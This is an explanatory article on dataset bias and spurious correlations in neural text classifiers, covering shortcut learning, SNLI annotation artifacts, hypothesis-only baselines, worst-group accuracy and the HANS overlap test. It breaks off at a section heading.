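# Dataset bias, spurious correlations and failure regions in neural text classifiers

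## What are a biased training set and a failure region?

A text classifier is a program that assigns each piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as positive or negative for a review, or toxic or harmless for a comment. Modern classifiers are neural networks that learn from labelled examples, so their behaviour depends on which examples were collected. Dataset bias means that some class, some feature of the text, or some combination of the two appears more or less often in the training data than in the text the classifier will be used on. Such bias can produce prejudice, but the term does not imply it. A classifier trained on biased data can label most inputs correctly and still fail on a recognisable kind of input, which is called a failure region.

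### Training and testing a classifier

Developers usually build a text classifier from a pretrained model, a network that has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of unlabelled text. The standard example is BERT, which Google released in 2018. Developers add a small output layer with one score per category, then fine-tune the model by continuing to train it on labelled examples of the task. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, fine-tuned BERT and two of its relatives on four standard English benchmarks. The fine-tuned models matched and often beat GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two general-purpose models working from prompts, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. Small fine-tuned classifiers are therefore still a sensible choice for this kind of work, and their failures still matter.

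Fine-tuning needs something to minimise, and the ordinary choice is the average loss over the training examples. This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM):

$$L(\theta)=\frac{\ell_1(\theta)+\ell_2(\theta)+\dots+\ell_N(\theta)}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss on example $i$, a penalty that grows as the model gives the correct label less probability. Training looks for the parameters that minimize $L(\theta)$. Every example has the same weight, and a kind of text that makes up 5% of the data supplies 5% of the terms in the sum. A low loss counts the same whether it comes from reading the sentiment or from some other cue.

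Developers then measure accuracy on a held-out test set, which contains examples not used in training. They usually create it by splitting one dataset at random. This is a good way to detect memorisation, since a model that has only memorised its training reviews will do badly on new ones. But if the dataset is skewed, the test set will have the same skew, apart from sampling noise, so test accuracy won't reveal the problem.

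Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing once position no longer predicted shape. Testing only on same-layout pictures could not have shown whether it had learned a rule about shape or about position. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) similarly argued in *Beyond Accuracy* that held-out sets for language tasks contain the biases of the training data, so they may overstate how well a model will do in the real world.

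### A running example

*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical training set for a beer-review sentiment classifier, in which professional critics write formally and give low ratings, while high ratings come in casual language. The paper's benchmark instead pairs formal language with positive sentiment, but the direction doesn't matter for this example. Suppose the training set has 10,000 reviews, distributed as follows (the numbers are invented).

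| | Casual style | Formal style |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | 4,750 | 250 |
| **Negative** | 250 | 4,750 |

The opinion a review expresses is the core feature, meaning the feature the task is about. Style is spuriously correlated with the label, because the link holds in this set of reviews but a critic can also love a beer. If the trained classifier relies on style, style is its shortcut. This often happens when style is easier to learn than opinion, but not always.

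*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) gives a counterexample from natural language inference (NLI), the task of saying whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. In the training data, the odds of one label were ten times as high when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no". By the paper's test, neither of the two models examined relied on this pattern.

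The crude rule "casual means positive, formal means negative" gets 9,500 of the 10,000 reviews right. Those reviews are bias-aligned, and the 500 it gets wrong are bias-conflicting. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) defines the two terms by whether the unintended rule classifies the example correctly. The share of aligned examples is the bias strength, $p$, here 0.95. The 500 conflicting reviews are the only training examples that penalise the crude rule. Whether a review is aligned depends on both its text and its label, so nobody can sort unlabelled reviews into the two kinds by style alone.

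Researchers divide real datasets in the same way. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) divides CivilComments, a collection of online comments, into four cells by whether a comment is toxic and whether an attribute is present. For MultiNLI, a large NLI dataset, *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) forms six cells by crossing the three labels with the presence or absence of a negation word such as "never". The smallest cell, entailment with a negation word, contains only 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

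### Four ways to skew the table

A correlation is one of several things that can be wrong with such a table. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four basic shifts between the training data and the data the classifier is used on. The table below adapts them to the beer reviews, with 10,000 reviews in every row.

| | Casual positive | Formal positive | Casual negative | Formal negative |
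|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skew | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Unequal classes | 4,500 | 4,500 | 500 | 500 |
| Unequally common feature | 4,500 | 500 | 4,500 | 500 |
| Feature-label correlation | 4,750 | 250 | 250 | 4,750 |
| Empty cell | 5,000 | 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

Yang and colleagues separate the effects with Bayes' theorem. Write $x$ for a review, $y$ for its label, $x_{core}$ for the opinion expressed and $a$ for the style:

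$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{core}\mid y)}{P(x_{core})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{core})}{P(a\mid x_{core})}\cdot P(y)$$

They assume that the first factor is the same in training and in use. Unequal class sizes affect the last factor. If 90% of reviews are positive, "positive" is the more likely label before the text is taken into account.

A feature-label correlation changes the middle factor. If we ignore the opinion for simplicity, casual style has probability 0.95 among positive reviews, 0.05 among negative ones and 0.5 overall. Seeing it therefore multiplies the probability of "positive" by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 and that of "negative" by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. When casual style is just more common than formal style, 90% of reviews with either label are casual, so the factor is 1 for both labels and style doesn't help predict the label. But the classifier then has only 1,000 formal reviews from which to learn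 how formal writers praise and complain.

If one cell is empty and the other three are not, the feature and the label are correlated. Unlike a correlation with a few exceptions, "formal means negative" then has none in the data, so there are no rare examples to give more weight. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the result with a classifier trained on black dogs, white cats and brown cats, which labels a white dog "cat" with high confidence. The fourth type in Yang and colleagues' scheme is broader than one empty cell. It covers a feature missing from training altogether, as if the data included no formal reviews, positive or negative.

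Real datasets mix these skews and are not always easy to classify. Yang and colleagues mark CivilComments as having both unequal classes and unequally common attributes. They list MultiNLI under unequally common attributes alone, whereas Sagawa and colleagues use it as an example of spurious correlation. Both descriptions have some basis, because few of the sentence pairs contain a negation word, and Ravuru and Srivastava report that the word "never" multiplies the odds of a contradiction label by 2.86.

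### Failure regions and scattered errors

A failure region is a describable set of inputs on which a classifier's error rate is far above its average. Suppose a classifier fine-tuned on the skewed beer reviews labels 98% of aligned reviews correctly but only 30% of conflicting ones. On 10,000 test reviews from the same source, it makes 190 mistakes among the 9,500 aligned reviews and 350 among the 500 conflicting ones. The conflicting reviews, which are formal praise and casual complaints, are a failure region because they make up 5% of the data but account for about 65% of the mistakes.

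*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) formalizes nearly the same idea. The expected loss inside the set must exceed the expected loss over all inputs by more than a chosen margin $\epsilon$, and the set should be as coherent as possible. Coherence matters because the 540 misclassified reviews form a set with a 100% error rate, but that set doesn't help predict which other reviews the classifier will get wrong.

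A second classifier might also make 540 mistakes, but spread evenly at 5.4% in every cell, so that only about 27 fall on conflicting reviews. Mislabelled or garbled reviews could produce errors like these. Both classifiers have the same average accuracy, but only the second classifier's accuracy stays the same for any mixture of casual and formal reviews. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes a single failure case from a failure mode in large language models. A failure mode is narrower than a failure region, because its cases must share an underlying cause as well as a pattern.

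A failure region is specific to a particular model. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a BERT sentiment classifier that scored 92.7% on its standard benchmark. It failed on 84.8% of simple sentences that state a negative expectation and negate it at the end (the writer thought the flight would be awful, but it wasn't). RoBERTa, a related model with more pretraining, failed on 7.2% of the same sentences. Ribeiro and colleagues did not trace the difference to skewed data, and a failure region can have other causes.

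The literature has several names for neighbouring ideas:

- A *minority group* is a rare cell of the table. The term describes the data, and a classifier may handle such a group perfectly well.
- A *slice* is a coherent subgroup that a domain expert would recognise. *Domino* (2022) uses the word in this sense and looks for the slices on which a classifier does worse.
- A *blind spot* is much the same thing. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) defines it, for images, as a group united by a concept people can understand on which accuracy is lower.
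- *Unknown unknowns*, in Lakkaraju and colleagues' usage, are inputs that a model gets wrong with high confidence. They expect those that come from biased training data to cluster in particular parts of the input space.

A cluster of errors is a failure region only if the model does badly on the full set of texts that fit the cluster's description. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that a model that does badly on an automatically discovered slice often does not do badly on the complete set the slice seems to represent. For example, a search might return forty misclassified reviews that all concern stout, even though the model's accuracy on stout reviews in general is normal.

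### What the average leaves out

Average accuracy is a weighted sum. If group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the test set and the classifier has accuracy $A_g$ on it, then

$$A=\sum_g w_g A_g$$

For the first beer classifier this gives 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 94.6%. Even if it got every conflicting review wrong, the average would fall by only 1.5 points. On a test set split evenly between aligned and conflicting reviews, the same classifier scores 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 64%.

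Two hypothetical classifiers are useful for comparison. One applies only the style rule, and the other ignores style and is right 93% of the time in every cell.

| Test set | Aligned share | First classifier | Style rule only | Style ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 95% | 94.6% | 95% | 93% |
| Evenly split | 50% | 64% | 50% | 93% |
| Conflicting only | 0% | 30% | 0% | 93% |
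| Reversed | 5% | 33.4% | 5% | 93% |

A developer who picks the candidate that scores best on the ordinary test set will pick the style rule, the only one that ignores the opinion. That choice maximises accuracy if the classifier only ever sees reviews in the same proportions. The skew becomes a bias, in the sense used here, when the proportions change.

The last row is a reversed test set, in which the correlation between shortcut and label is the opposite of the one in training. On a balanced two-way task, a classifier that had learned nothing would score about 50%, so a score of 33.4% shows that the cue is causing wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues had a language model rewrite Yelp reviews in formal or casual style, with formal versions more common at higher star ratings, and then built a second test set, which they call an "anti-test set", with the probabilities reversed. BERT's accuracy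 at predicting the star rating fell from 60.8% on the ordinary test set to 41.5% on the reversed one. Building such a set requires knowing, or at least suspecting, which feature to reverse.

Worst-group accuracy, another summary of the table, is the lowest accuracy in any cell. A classifier's accuracy on any test set made from these cells is a weighted average of the cell accuracies, so it cannot fall below the accuracy in the worst cell. Worst-group accuracy can also reveal differences within the conflicting group. If the 30% came from 40% on casual complaints and 20% on formal praise, worst-group accuracy would be 20%.

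Sagawa and colleagues reported in 2019 that BERT, trained by ERM on MultiNLI, reached 82.5% accuracy on average but 65.7% in its worst group. It had classified at least 99.9% of that group's training examples correctly, so training accuracy did not reveal the problem either. Ravuru and Srivastava still found a gap in 2026, when BERT trained on CivilComments reached 92.59% on average but 58.97% in the worst of 16 groups. Each group pairs one of the two labels with one of eight demographic identities. RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was even lower, at 55.66%.

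Worst-group accuracy has its own weaknesses. Someone must choose the groups in advance and label the test examples by group, and in a group of 50 examples one answer changes the accuracy by two percentage points. Yang and colleagues also found that improving worst-group accuracy can lower worst-class precision (precision is the share of a classifier's predictions of a class that are correct). Worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy only while the kinds of text within each group stay the same. In tests on image data, *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the make-up of the minority group, and the worst-group accuracy of one method designed to protect such groups dropped by about 34.7%.

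## How do skews get into text datasets, and which correlations are spurious?

Some skews reflect the world, as when most comments on a site are harmless. Others come from the way people write, choose or label the examples. Researchers have studied the second kind closely in the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a 2015 collection of 570,152 sentence pairs.

### How crowd workers wrote the SNLI hypotheses

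In NLI, the first sentence of a pair is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. To build SNLI, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015, *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*) recruited about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a photograph's caption, which served as the premise, but not the photograph. The worker then wrote three hypotheses: one that was definitely true of the photo (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). This kept the three classes almost equal in size, so any skew in SNLI lies in the wording.

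For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true sentence, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as one that might be true, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a false one.

A worker who needs to write a false sentence quickly can negate the caption or say that the people in it are asleep. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found traces of such habits for all three labels. They used the term "annotation artifacts" for these patterns in the text, which result from how the annotators did the task.

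| Label requested | Likely habit | Traces in the hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Make the caption vaguer | "animal" for "dog", "instrument" for "guitar", "at least" for an exact number |
| Neutral | Add a plausible detail | "tall", "sad", "favorite", clauses that give a purpose |
| Contradiction | Negate, or name an incompatible activity | "nobody", "no", "sleeping" |

The length of a hypothesis also hints at its label. Half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens (words and punctuation marks) are neutral, while a similar share of those with five or fewer are entailments. Some workers seem to have written true sentences by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words found in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Together, these cues let a simple classifier label about 67% of SNLI correctly from the hypothesis alone.

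Gururangan and colleagues inferred the habits from word counts and sentence lengths, so the habits are a plausible explanation, but nobody observed them directly. The instructions probably contributed, because their example sentences contain "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause, all of which appear as cues in the finished data.

Checking the labels one by one would not have revealed the problem, because every example can be correct while the dataset as a whole is skewed. For instance, the sentence "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" does contradict a caption that describes a woman selling bamboo sticks. Bowman and colleagues had four more people label about 57,000 of the pairs, and 98% of those pairs received a majority label.

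Language models given the same job produce similar skews. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave almost the same instructions to GPT-4 and to two open models from 2023, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Each model wrote hypotheses for a third of the SNLI training captions. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in 133,629 training pairs, and 92% of its hypotheses containing "swimming" were contradictions. In a human-written training set of the same size, the most frequent word linked so strongly to contradiction was "sleeping", which occurred 1,747 times. BERT classifiers given only the hypotheses reached 86–96% accuracy on the machine-written sets, compared with 72% on the human-written one. Haste and low pay can't explain the machine-written cues. Asking for a sentence to fit each label may be enough to produce them, although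 the models may also have learned these patterns from human text.

### Three ways to link a feature to a label

In SNLI, workers were given a label and wrote text to fit it. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) separates this mechanism from two others. It builds on the causal diagrams in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021), in which an arrow runs from a cause to its effect.

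**The label can produce the feature** through writers' habits. Asking workers to write a contradiction leads them to use negation, which puts words like "nobody" into the hypothesis. Different writers or instructions could weaken the link between the word and the label without changing what contradiction means.

**A hidden common cause produces both the label and the feature** (label ← common cause → feature). Veitch and colleagues imagine a classifier that predicts whether shoppers will vote a product review helpful. People who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothing, and book buyers may also vote reviews helpful more often. Positive wording then goes with helpfulness because both depend on the type of product, and the link disappears if the site stops selling books.

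**Selection links them** (label → inclusion in the dataset ← feature). Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, which most romantic comedies get but only excellent horror films do. Of 100 romantic comedies and 100 horror films, half of each genre is good. If the dataset includes 45 good and 45 bad romantic comedies, along with 20 good horror films and no bad ones, every horror film in it is good, even though genre and quality are uncorrelated in the full set of films.

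Grunenwald and colleagues built each mechanism into three datasets: Amazon book reviews labelled helpful or unhelpful, news articles in four topics, and film descriptions labelled thriller or romance. For the first mechanism, they inserted a word that usually matched the label, such as "moon" or "sun", throughout each text. For the second, they drew a hidden value, changed some labels to agree with it and inserted a word that indicated it. For selection, they chose which texts to keep without inserting any words. For instance, they kept mostly long romance descriptions and short thriller ones, so that length predicted genre. They then used ERM to train a linear classifier on top of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, keeping DistilBERT's parameters fixed. The table shows accuracy on held-out data with the same correlation as the training data, followed by accuracy on a test set with the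 correlation reversed.

| Mechanism | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label produces feature | 81.4% → 11.7% | 81.0% → 41.7% | 81.2% → 14.7% |
| Hidden common cause | 86.9% → 50.1% | 86.2% → 24.4% | 74.0% → 62.2% |
| Selection | 84.3% → 54.4% | 92.6% → 75.6% | 79.4% → 20.9% |

Accuracy fell in all nine cases, so any of the three mechanisms can give a classifier a shortcut. The mechanisms can't be ranked by the size of the drop, because the constructions differ in more than the direction of the arrows. For example, the first construction included random errors in 20% of the training labels, which made the opinion or topic a less reliable guide to the label.

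The right way to check a trained classifier depends on the mechanism that created the skew. Suppose the helpfulness classifier should ignore whether a review is positive or negative. One check is whether it predicts "helpful" equally often for positive and negative reviews. A second check makes the same comparison separately among reviews that are helpful and among those that are not. Veitch and colleagues prove that if the text determines helpfulness and a common cause links helpfulness to sentiment, a classifier unaffected by sentiment must pass the first check. If selection created the link instead, and the link is purely spurious, the classifier must pass the second. The second check also applies where the label causes the text, as in SNLI.

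The two checks generally conflict. A classifier that was always right would pass the second but fail the first whenever positive reviews in the test data were helpful more often than negative ones. Even passing the appropriate check does not prove that the classifier ignores sentiment, because both checks compare groups of reviews rather than two versions of the same review.

### Why even a slight bias becomes detectable

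The causal diagrams describe where a link comes from. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) studied how strong the link will be and when a statistical test will find it. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature, taken alone, gives any information about the label. With two equally common labels, half of all reviews containing "amazing" would have to be positive, as would half of those containing any other word.

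They model biased collection as rejection sampling. Someone draws an example from an ideal dataset that meets this condition. If the example contains the word and has the disfavoured label, the person throws it away with probability $r$ and draws again. Take 200 candidate reviews containing "amazing", 100 positive and 100 negative, with $r=0.5$. All the positive ones survive and so do about 50 of the negative ones, which makes two thirds of the remaining reviews positive. In general,

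$$P(\text{positive}\mid\text{"amazing"})=\frac{1/2}{1/2+(1-r)/2}=\frac{1}{2-r}$$

The share rises from 0.5 when $r=0$ to 1 when $r=1$. The model approximates the outcome of many kinds of bias, including the priming effect of instructions, but Gardner and colleagues don't suggest that annotators actually work this way. In the model, a larger dataset doesn't remove the skew, because the formula doesn't include $n$, the number of examples containing the word.

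What does change with $n$ is the strength of the evidence. Let $\hat p$ be the observed share of those examples that have a given label, and $p_0$ the share expected without bias. The z-statistic measures the gap between them in standard errors:

$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

If the gap stays the same, $z$ grows with the square root of $n$. A weak bias of $r=0.1$ gives a share of about 52.6% instead of 50%. The expected $z$ is then 0.5 after 100 occurrences, 5.3 after 10,000 and 53 after a million. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words at once, so they set a strict threshold, equivalent to a $z$ of about 5. This weak bias would reach it after roughly 9,000 occurrences. Any fixed bias, however small, will pass the threshold if the dataset grows large enough.

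"Nobody" in SNLI is an extreme case. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, a study of reweighting, counted 2,368 training examples that contain the word and have the label contradiction, against 13 with any other label. So $n=2{,}381$ and $\hat p=2{,}368/2{,}381\approx0.9945$. SNLI has three equally common labels, so $p_0=1/3$, and

$$z=\frac{0.9945-0.3333}{\sqrt{(1/3)(2/3)/2{,}381}}\approx\frac{0.6612}{0.00966}\approx68.4$$

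The next table compares "nobody" with two invented words.

| Word | Occurrences | Share with its commonest label | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| "nobody" | 2,381 | 99.5% | 68.4 |
| Invented rare word | 5 | 100% | 3.2 |
| Invented common word | 20,000 | 40% | 20 |

Ranking words by share alone would put the rare word first, though its five matching labels could easily be chance. (The formula is unreliable for so few examples, but the exact probability of five contradictions in a row is 0.4%, which is also far too high to pass the strict threshold.) The common word is much more weakly linked to its label than "nobody" but still passes easily. In SNLI, the words with the highest $z$ for the neutral label are "to" and "for", which few people would have suspected.

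A high $z$ therefore means that a link is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't show that the link is strong or that a classifier relies on it. When Gardner and colleagues repeated the test on a random 24% of SNLI, it flagged many fewer words, although the sample came from the same biased process. They also fine-tuned ALBERT, a small relative of BERT, on SNLI and then fed it single words. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ and the 50 with the lowest. The model gave the label 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points more probability, on average, for the high-scoring words. This suggests that the model learned weak links as well as strong ones, but one-word inputs are so unnatural that the result may not apply to full sentences.

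More annotators would reduce some of these biases. Gardner and colleagues expect individual habits, such as one person's fondness for "sleeping" and another's for "cat", to average out. But adding workers would not remove the habits they all share. Every SNLI worker read the same example about the dogs, so it would have influenced another 2,500 workers too.

### Which correlations count as spurious?

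Researchers agree that the word "nobody" predicts contradiction in SNLI, but they disagree about what makes such a correlation spurious. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) examined how published papers use the term and found very few that gave a causal definition. Instead, 44% of the papers judged a correlation by whether it holds on new data, 36% by whether it is relevant to the task, 28% by whether using it does harm, and 18% by whether a person would use it. Some papers used more than one of these standards, which can conflict. For example, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, point out that the link between "amazing" and positive sentiment reflects how people really praise things, yet a model that relies on it will misread sarcasm.

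Gardner and colleagues take the strictest position, arguing that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious in a language-understanding task, because context can reverse what any word contributes. They include "amazing" as well as "nobody". They acknowledge that their argument depends on the dataset's purpose. Using "amazing" is sensible for classifying film reviews accurately, but it interferes with testing whether a machine understands how people express sentiment. Under their definition, counting words and labels is enough to measure spuriousness.

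Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that counting how often words occur with labels isn't enough to tell which correlations are spurious. If the reviewers in a dataset like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label. In "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The label is counterfactually invariant to "pizza", meaning that it stays the same when only that word changes. Reviewers who dislike pizza are also easier to imagine than reviewers who use "amazing" as a criticism. The correlation with "pizza" is therefore more likely to fail on new data.

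Eisenstein uses a toy grammar to show that neither property implies the other. If 90% of pizza reviews are positive and 90% of sushi reviews are negative, the food predicts the label even though swapping the food never changes it. For the opposite case, suppose that a dataset contains these four sentences equally often:

| Sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| The pizza was delicious | Positive |
| The pizza wasn't delicious | Negative |
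| The pizza was disappointing | Negative |
| The pizza wasn't disappointing | Positive |

In Eisenstein's example, every word appears equally often with both labels, so counting words would reveal no correlation with the label. But exchanging "was" and "wasn't", or "delicious" and "disappointing", changes the label every time. If negation were slightly rarer, as it would be in most real reviews, at least one of these words would start to predict the label, even though no one introduced a bias. Eisenstein concludes that correlations of this kind are nearly universal in language data, and that finding the harmful ones requires knowledge of the task.

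Designing a test for spurious correlations requires knowing which features should affect the label. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes two kinds of test. An invariance test changes something that should not matter, such as which food the text mentions, and checks that the prediction stays the same. A sensitivity test makes a small change that reverses the true label, such as adding a negation, and checks that the prediction changes too.

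Negation shows why a test for one kind of feature can be wrong for another. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate features that are irrelevant to a label from features that are necessary but not sufficient for it. They use two probabilities:

- The *probability of necessity* concerns examples that have both the feature and the label. It is the probability that the label would change if something else replaced the feature.
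- The *probability of sufficiency* concerns examples that have neither. It is the probability that adding the feature would produce the label.

In "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", the director's name has low probabilities of necessity and sufficiency, because changing it or adding it to another sentence rarely affects the sentiment. In the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow", "not" is necessary for the contradiction but not sufficient, since adding "not" to an arbitrary hypothesis need not make it contradict its premise. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency, so both features count as spurious, even though a good classifier should ignore the director's name and use "not". Estimating the two probabilities usually means editing examples and having people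 relabel them, which is far more work than counting words.

The three approaches treat "nobody" differently. Under Gardner and colleagues' definition, its correlation with contradiction is spurious because 99.5% of the examples containing it have that label. Eisenstein's invariance criterion gives no reason to ignore the word, because changing it can change the label. If the premise is "A man is playing a guitar", then "Nobody is playing a guitar" contradicts it, but "Somebody is playing a guitar" follows from it. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, the word is necessary in many contexts but not sufficient, since "Nobody is in the street" follows from "The street is empty". The shortcut is to predict contradiction whenever the word appears, and SNLI encourages this because the workers' habits made examples like the empty street rare.

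An invariance test that replaces "nobody" would penalise a classifier for correctly changing its prediction. A better test keeps the word and changes the rest of the text so that the label changes, though this can introduce new difficulties. Joshi and colleagues found this with word overlap between premise and hypothesis, another feature that is necessary but not sufficient for entailment. They used HANS, a set of test sentences in which high overlap does not guarantee entailment. RoBERTa-large, trained on MultiNLI, got 56.2% of the non-entailed HANS examples right, compared with 93.6% of the non-entailed, high-overlap examples from MultiNLI itself. BERT scored 12.9% and 82.5%. Many HANS sentences use constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as certain passives, so some of the errors may come from unfamiliar grammar instead of the overlap shortcut.

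Differences in accuracy between groups also need careful interpretation. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large only on high-overlap examples, with all labels equally common, so that overlap could not predict the label. The model still did badly on low-overlap examples, especially entailments, which often require world knowledge rather than word matching. When they repeated the experiment with an irrelevant feature, two exclamation marks at the end of the hypothesis, accuracy was nearly the same with and without the marks. A gap between groups is therefore good evidence of a shortcut when the feature is irrelevant, but with a feature like overlap or negation, one group may be harder.

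## What errors do skews in existing datasets produce?

### Labelling a sentence pair from one sentence

A classifier given only the hypothesis can't compare it with the premise, so it should do no better than always predicting the most common label. On SNLI, that baseline is right 34.3% of the time, but fastText, the simple classifier Gururangan and colleagues used, scored about twice that from the hypothesis alone. On MultiNLI, whose premises come from several genres of speech and writing, fastText scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for the baseline.

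Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same hypothesis-only test on ten datasets with a recurrent neural network. On six, it did better than always guessing the most common label. The largest gains came on SNLI and MultiNLI, where crowd workers had written a hypothesis for each label. But the network also scored 86.6% on a dataset that researchers had generated automatically from annotations made for another task, where the best published result was 80.6%. Crowd workers' habits are therefore not the only source of clues to the label in the hypotheses.

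These scores show that the hypotheses contain clues to the label, but not how much a classifier given both sentences relies on them. To study that, Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into the examples fastText got right, called Easy, and the ones it got wrong, called Hard. The best of three ordinary NLI models scored 93.4% on the Easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the Hard part. On MultiNLI the figures were 87.6% and 64.1%. The gap fits Gururangan and colleagues' conclusion that such models rely heavily on clues in the hypothesis, though Hard examples may also be difficult for other reasons. A model that used only fastText's clues would have scored close to zero on the Hard part, so the best model was also using something else, most likely the premise.

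A model that scores barely better than one that sees only the hypothesis may still have learned to use the premise. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a dataset collected in three rounds and designed to be hard for existing models. RoBERTa, trained on this dataset, scored 43.3% and 43.0% on the last two rounds, while a version that saw only hypotheses scored 42.6% and 41.5%. On MultiNLI, the full model scored 86.3% and the hypothesis-only version 51.9%, so the full model had learned to use the premise, but this didn't help it on the hardest examples.

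A dataset can contain shortcuts even if a hypothesis-only classifier scores poorly on it. On SICK, an older NLI dataset, Poliak and colleagues' network did no better than guessing the most common label. Yet Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work in which word overlap between the two sentences was highly predictive of SICK's labels. A hypothesis-only classifier is given just one of the sentences, so it can't measure overlap, and finding this shortcut requires a different test.

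### HANS and the overlap shortcut

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built such a test in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They suspected that models trained on MultiNLI would rely on three rules of thumb, which they call syntactic heuristics. In this table, each one after the first is a special case of the one above it.

| Heuristic | Predict entailment when the hypothesis is... | Example where this is wrong |
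|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made up of words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" |

MultiNLI has few training examples that would teach a model to avoid these heuristics. The overlap heuristic gives the right answer for 2,158 training examples and the wrong one for 261. For the subsequence heuristic the counts are 1,274 and 72, and for the constituent heuristic 1,004 and 58. In 133 of the 261 examples that contradict the overlap heuristic, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as with "I don't care" and "I care", so a model can learn a second shortcut for negation and still rely on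 overlap elsewhere.

HANS, the resulting test set, has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from 30 templates. For every pair, one of the heuristics predicts entailment, which is correct exactly half the time. Models only have to label each pair as entailment or non-entailment, so random guessing would score 50%. McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MultiNLI in the relevant constructions, so unfamiliar verbs are unlikely to explain a model's failure.

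The next table gives their results for BERT, followed by the accuracy Ravuru and Srivastava measured in 2026 on the non-entailed pairs, averaged over three training runs.

| Heuristic | BERT, entailed (2019) | BERT, not entailed (2019) | BERT, not entailed (2026) | RoBERTa, not entailed (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% | 9.5% | 80.5% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% | 1.4% | 30.2% |
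| Constituent | 98% | 16% | 5.3% | 40.7% |

In 2019, BERT predicted entailment for almost every example in HANS, so its average accuracy across the six parts was about 55%, close to chance. Three older models did the same, scoring at most 11% on any non-entailed part. RoBERTa mostly avoids the general overlap heuristic, but it still scores below chance on the two narrower forms.

Crowd workers also found HANS hard, averaging 76% accuracy, while three linguists averaged 97%. The crowd workers were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so the heuristics don't seem to explain their mistakes.

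McCoy and colleagues attribute the failures mostly to the training data. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", although earlier research suggested that it can tell subjects from objects. When the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT's accuracy rose to 100% on all six parts of HANS.

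However, the added data could introduce a new shortcut. In one experiment, it included passive premises that did not entail their hypotheses, but none that did. BERT's accuracy on the kind left out then fell from 100% to 0%, probably because it had learned to predict non-entailment for every passive premise.

### Same data, different failures

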